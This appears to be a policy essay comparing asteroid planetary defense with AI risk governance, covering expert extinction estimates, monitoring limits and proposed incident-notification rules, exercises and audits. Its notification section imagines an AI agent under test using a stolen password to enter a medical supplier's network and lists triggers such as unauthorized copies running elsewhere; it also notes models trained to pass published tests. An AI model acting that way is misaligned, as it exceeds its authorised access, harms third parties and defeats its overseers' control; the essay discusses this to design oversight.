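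The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, which summarizes a 2022 paper by Seth Baum and three co-authors, draws a narrower lesson from asteroids, which is that policymakers can learn to take a risk seriously even when it has a high "giggle factor". It uses global warming to show the influence of industry, and nuclear weapons to show the danger of a race between countries. It also finds that efforts to reduce global risks often depend on support from the people who stand to lose by them. Planetary defense is a poor guide to winning that support, because its main opponents were scientists who wanted the money for other missions.

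*Existential AI risk*, by the economist Judith Chevalier (2025), uses asteroids to test how much governments will pay to avoid extinction. Chevalier was replying to Charles Jones, who had calculated that society should spend a substantial share of its income on reducing the risk from AI. She estimated the annual chance of an asteroid disaster that would kill all or much of the US population at 2.4 in a million, and guessed that about $3 billion of American spending had halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, which avoids about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. On these figures, the government paid about $750,000 per expected death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones used.

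Chevalier's cost per life is probably too low. About 40 percent of the risk she counts comes from asteroids that would destroy a single American city, but she treats each one as killing the whole U.S. population. Without those asteroids, the cost per life rises to about $1.2 million. It would rise further, to about $4.9 million, if a civilization-threatening impact killed a quarter of Americans, the share the Spaceguard workshop assumed for the world. Astronomers had also found most of the largest asteroids before NASA spent this money. The American record is therefore weaker evidence of underspending than she suggests.

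Chevalier's point about other countries is stronger. Each country gains when another pays to reduce a global risk, so each has a reason to wait, and few besides the United States and Europe spend much on asteroids. The problem could be worse with AI. If the United States restrained its own developers, she argues, other countries might speed up to capture the profits.

### What experts think the risk from AI is

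In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000. His figure for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, was about 1 in 10. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which reproduces the AI figure, describes his probabilities as very approximate. By these estimates, AI was 100,000 times as dangerous, but the asteroid figure was based on craters and telescope counts, while the AI figure was based on Ord's own judgement.

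Later estimates vary widely, partly because researchers asked about different outcomes.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Experienced forecasters in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about 0 to 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% | Mean of 16.2% |
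| Experts asked to assume rapid AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% | – |
| 241 language models in 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The 2023 figures are from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question. Those people had chosen to attend, and their average answer before the event was 50.5 percent. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the survey's organizers invited about 20,000 people. Only 2,778 took part, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined because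 he thought the questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. The result may therefore not represent the field.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, surveyed the experts in the fourth row. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that they put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent. The median expert thus attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, but only on the assumption of rapid progress.

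Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for Roman Yampolskiy. It gives 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton. Both shared the Turing Award with LeCun for the same research, yet their figures are at least a thousand times his. The list draws on secondary sources, and the figures don't all refer to the same outcome.

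*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that 241 models from 33 developers agree about the risk far more closely than people do. Their agreement is poor evidence about the risk itself, because the models learned from much the same human writing, in which 10 percent is a common figure. They may amount to only a few independent opinions.

### Should officials use these numbers?

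In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts. Asteroid forecasts have the first two kinds of support. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they understand the physics well enough to extend the pattern to large ones. But AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a theory that predicts whether people will lose control of it.

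A forecaster's good track record doesn't do much to support an estimate of a rare risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet because the two differ only on rare events, a standard scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters.

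Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement scenarios and other tools. She disclosed that Metaculus has an interest in the matter. Her argument works well for predictions that can be checked within a few years, such as whether a model will pass a certain test. It works less well for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if extinction occurred.

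Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 10 percent is not a measurement. But their argument applies equally to a confident figure of one in a million, so it gives officials no reason to assume the risk is negligible. They also make the asteroid figures sound firmer than they are. NASA's 2003 team knew roughly how often large objects hit, but its estimate of the remaining deaths from global effects ranged from 3 to 695 a year.

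Congress could act on such uncertain figures because a telescope is cheap and restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is with policies that place heavy burdens on people who may reasonably doubt the danger, such as a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to use. A duty to report incidents needs much less justification, and a government could defend it without any estimate of extinction risk.

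### Feature by feature

| Feature | Asteroids | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count the hazard? | Yes, by size | Models and incidents, but not the danger itself |
| Do experts agree? | Largely on how often impacts happen, less on the effects | No |
| Does watching lower the estimate? | Usually | Not reliably |
| Do people cause it? | No | Yes |
| Does an industry profit from it? | No | Yes |
| How fast does it change? | Hardly at all | Within months |
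| Does protection need power over private parties? | Rarely, except in an evacuation | Yes |

The asteroid and AI cases differ most in monitoring. Once astronomers have determined an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually rule out an impact for about a century. A successful safety test rules out much less, because a model can behave differently with new tools or instructions, and its developer will soon replace it. If testers examined 90 percent of the leading models and developers replaced them all within a year, the testers' coverage of the models in use would fall to zero unless they tested the replacements. Tests can also raise the estimated risk by revealing an unexpected ability.

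People cause the risk from AI, so they can reduce it at the source, which they can't do with asteroids. Willis and colleagues list options such as pausing development until safety rules exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and retaining the ability to undo changes to a system. Unlike an asteroid, though, a company may respond to monitoring by withholding its most worrying model from testers or moving the work abroad.

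Companies that expect to earn billions from AI can hire lobbyists and outbid the government for the people who know how to test it. They also know more about their own systems than any official does. NASA, by contrast, makes or funds nearly all asteroid discoveries.

### An office that regulates nobody

The PDCO can study any asteroid its telescopes can see, without asking anyone's permission. It pays observatories, drafts warnings and persuades other agencies to help. These modest powers are enough for finding asteroids because no private party controls access to the hazard.

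An AI office with the same legal powers as the PDCO would be much weaker in practice. It could fund research on testing, keep a record of incidents and organize exercises, but companies would decide which models it could examine and when. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, already works this way, so copying the PDCO would largely reproduce an existing body, perhaps with a larger budget.

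An AI office could see as much as the PDCO does only if it had a legal right to examine the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally, and if companies had to report serious incidents. Some part of government would also need authority to delay a dangerous model's release or order its developer to shut it down. Planetary defense offers no precedent for that authority, so aviation and medicine regulators, which license private companies' products, are better examples to follow.

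### Thirty-six years and the pace of AI

NASA opened the PDCO almost 36 years after the Alvarez paper. The first request from a House committee had come ten years after the paper, and a legal duty to search after twenty-five. This delay carried little risk. At one impact per million years, the chance that an object over 1 kilometre would hit Earth during those 36 years was about 1 in 28,000, and the annual chance did not rise over that period.

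AI has changed much faster. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the systems complete about half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. In 2008 Congress gave the White House two years to recommend an agency to handle asteroids. In that time, the tasks would become about 13 times longer at the slower rate and about 300 times longer at the faster one.

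The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, and either trend could stop. METR also warned in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above about 16 hours. Still, even the slower trend makes the asteroid timetable useless for AI.

The government set up CAISI quickly, in 2023, but the office still has no statute behind it. The asteroid program took decades to build, but by the time its 2020 deadline passed, it had a legal duty that had survived several changes of President. An AI office needs similar durability within a year or two, so the measures that can start without a new agency deserve attention first.

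Research on which measures would work best is at an early stage. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts because the effectiveness of existing measures was still uncertain. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer in rounds and can revise their views. Expert opinion can help rank the options, but it can't replace trying them.

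### A numerical goal in law

The closest thing to the 140-metre goal is a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The threshold determines which models face extra rules but does not set how many the government must examine.

Congress could use a similar threshold to set a goal for AI, such as having government testers examine 90 percent of new models above a certain level of ability before release. Developers would have to tell the government about each of these models in advance, or it could not know how many there were. Test results would also have to expire when the developer substantially changed the model.

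A goal like this could reward hasty tests, since a shallow test would count as much as a thorough one. NASA has less of this problem because an orbit is either good enough to predict an asteroid's path or it is not. Congress could require the testers to complete a published list of tests before they count a model, but developers might then train their models to pass those tests. The goal is therefore much more useful for measuring whether the testers are doing their work than for measuring whether the country is safe.

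### A duty to name a responsible agency

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is preparing a report on the government's role in AI, but its instructions don't require it to say which agency should do what. Congress could require it to name the agency responsible for each job: testing models, issuing warnings, stopping a dangerous system and managing the damage.

Congress told the White House in 2008 to recommend an agency to be responsible for asteroid defense and in 2010 to assign one, but neither law included a default in case the White House left part of the job unassigned. An AI law could include one, for instance by making the Secretary of Commerce responsible for testing if the President named nobody within 180 days.

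John Holdren did not name an agency to deflect asteroids, on the grounds that the right one depends on the case. That reason is stronger for AI, because nobody knows what form an AI emergency would take. An agency chosen hastily could also be blamed for failures it had no power to prevent. But a law can let the President transfer command during an emergency and still make one agency responsible for preparing for it.

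### A coordination office

The Super Intelligence Force already coordinates, but its members have other jobs and its only fixed task ends with the report. A lasting version would need its own staff, a budget line and a basis in law. It would also need an official below cabinet level who worked only on AI risk, as the Planetary Defense Officer works only on asteroids.

Deciding where in government to put an equivalent office for AI is harder. NASA's auditors found that planetary defense suffered inside a directorate devoted to scientific discovery. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because it exists largely to promote American business. The conflict is stronger for a task force charged with keeping America ahead in AI. An office close to the President would have more influence over other agencies but less protection from politics.

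Some people will reasonably object that an office without power does harm by making the problem look solved, so Congress might feel less pressure to pass real rules. The asteroid record gives this worry some support, since the government has had a planetary defense office for almost eleven years and still has no agency responsible for carrying out a deflection.

### A notification rule, worked through

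NASA's duty to warn others when an asteroid's chance of impact passes 1 percent worked well for 2024 YR4. The closest practice in AI is the incident reporting that California requires and New York will soon require. A federal rule could build on those state rules.

**Trigger.** Nobody can calculate a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, so the rule has to use events that people can observe. A developer would have to send a notice if any of these happened, in public use or in its own tests:

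1. An AI system enters someone else's computers without permission.
2. The developer cannot stop or monitor a system, or finds an unauthorized copy running elsewhere.
3. Tests show that a model could give serious help to someone making a weapon of mass destruction.
4. A system's actions cause a death or disrupt an essential service such as electricity.

**Sender.** A named officer at the company would send the notice, and a deputy would cover nights and holidays. Employees, outside testers and victims could also report directly, because a company may be slow to report itself.

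**Recipients.** Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would receive every notice, since it already responds to urgent attacks on computer networks. It would tell any victim first, then the National Security Council and CAISSI. It would also notify the Energy Department of nuclear dangers, the health department of biological ones, the State Department if another country was affected, and FEMA if people might need relief. The relevant committees of Congress would hear within a week.

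**Deadline.** The company would have to report within 24 hours of having good reason to think that a trigger applied, or within two hours if the system was still causing harm. It would send an update within 72 hours and a full account within 15 days.

Suppose that at nine on a Friday evening an engineer discovers that an AI agent under test has used a stolen password to enter a medical supplier's network, and that the agent is still active there. The first trigger applies, so the company must send a notice by eleven stating what the agent did, which networks it reached, whether the company has stopped it, and what is still unknown. The agency calls the supplier, which can disconnect its computers, and alerts the White House, CAISSI and the health department. The company sends its update by Monday evening. Once CAISSI has checked the company's evidence that the agent has stopped and left no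 copies, the agency sends everyone an all-clear, as NASA did for 2024 YR4.

Under California's timetable, by contrast, the company might have had 15 days to report the break-in, if the state's law covered it at all.

The weak point in applying this arrangement to AI is that the company sending the notice may have a reason to hide the incident. NASA gains nothing by hiding an asteroid, and astronomers elsewhere can check its calculations. A company that reports an AI incident may face lawsuits and lose customers. The law would therefore need to penalize concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and should stop regulators from treating a prompt notice as an admission of fault. Companies could also send too many notices, because automated systems often try to open things they should not. A review after six months could raise the threshold for reporting harmless cases.

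Congress would have to pass a law to bind every developer. In the meantime, the government could put the same terms into its own contracts with AI companies.

### Exercises

An exercise could test whether that Friday notice would reach the right people. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency did something similar on a small scale in 2024, when it held two tabletop exercises with companies and other agencies. It then published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents in January 2025.

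An exercise on catastrophic risk from AI would need a wider group, including health officials, power companies and the people at AI developers who can switch off a system. The organizers would also have to invent much more than NASA does, because physics limits what an asteroid can do, while scenario writers can give an AI system any ability the plot needs. Players may therefore learn more about the writers' assumptions than about the hazard. Organizers can reduce this problem by starting with consequences that agencies already understand, such as a long power cut, and varying the cause.

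Some gaps also came up repeatedly in the asteroid exercises and were not closed. An AI exercise should therefore end by assigning each gap to a named person to fix by a set date.

### Outside audits

Six AI companies agreed in the White House accord of September 2026 to use outside auditors. NASA's experience is only partly relevant, because its Inspector General audits the agency and has never had to audit a company that profits from the hazard. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A law could have the government approve the auditors and set the questions, while the companies still paid for the audits.

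Even independent auditors would struggle, because testers of AI agents, unlike accountants, have no agreed standards. For now, auditors could check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported incidents on time.

The government's own work is easier to audit. The Commerce Department already has an Inspector General, who could examine CAISI without a new law and ask why it stopped publishing its findings. But an audit may not fix the problems it finds. NASA's second audit found many of the same staffing problems that the first had described eleven years earlier.

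### Yearly reports to Congress

The closest existing reporting duty is the assessment of catastrophic risks that Homeland Security must send to Congress every ten years. If METR's slower trend holds, the tasks AI can complete would become almost four times as long in a year, so even yearly reports would often be out of date. Quarterly reports would be more useful if they were short and always gave the same figures: how many models the testers examined, how many requests for access companies refused, how many incident notices arrived and how many were late.

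Some of this would have to stay secret, particularly details that could help someone build a weapon. Congress could receive those in a classified annex and still publish the counts.

The bigger difficulty is that officials can report a failure indefinitely without correcting it. NASA told Congress for years that it would miss the 140-metre goal. An AI law could require the responsible official to testify in public after two poor reports in a row and to state what money or authority would fix the problem. Congress could still refuse, but it would know what the office lacked.
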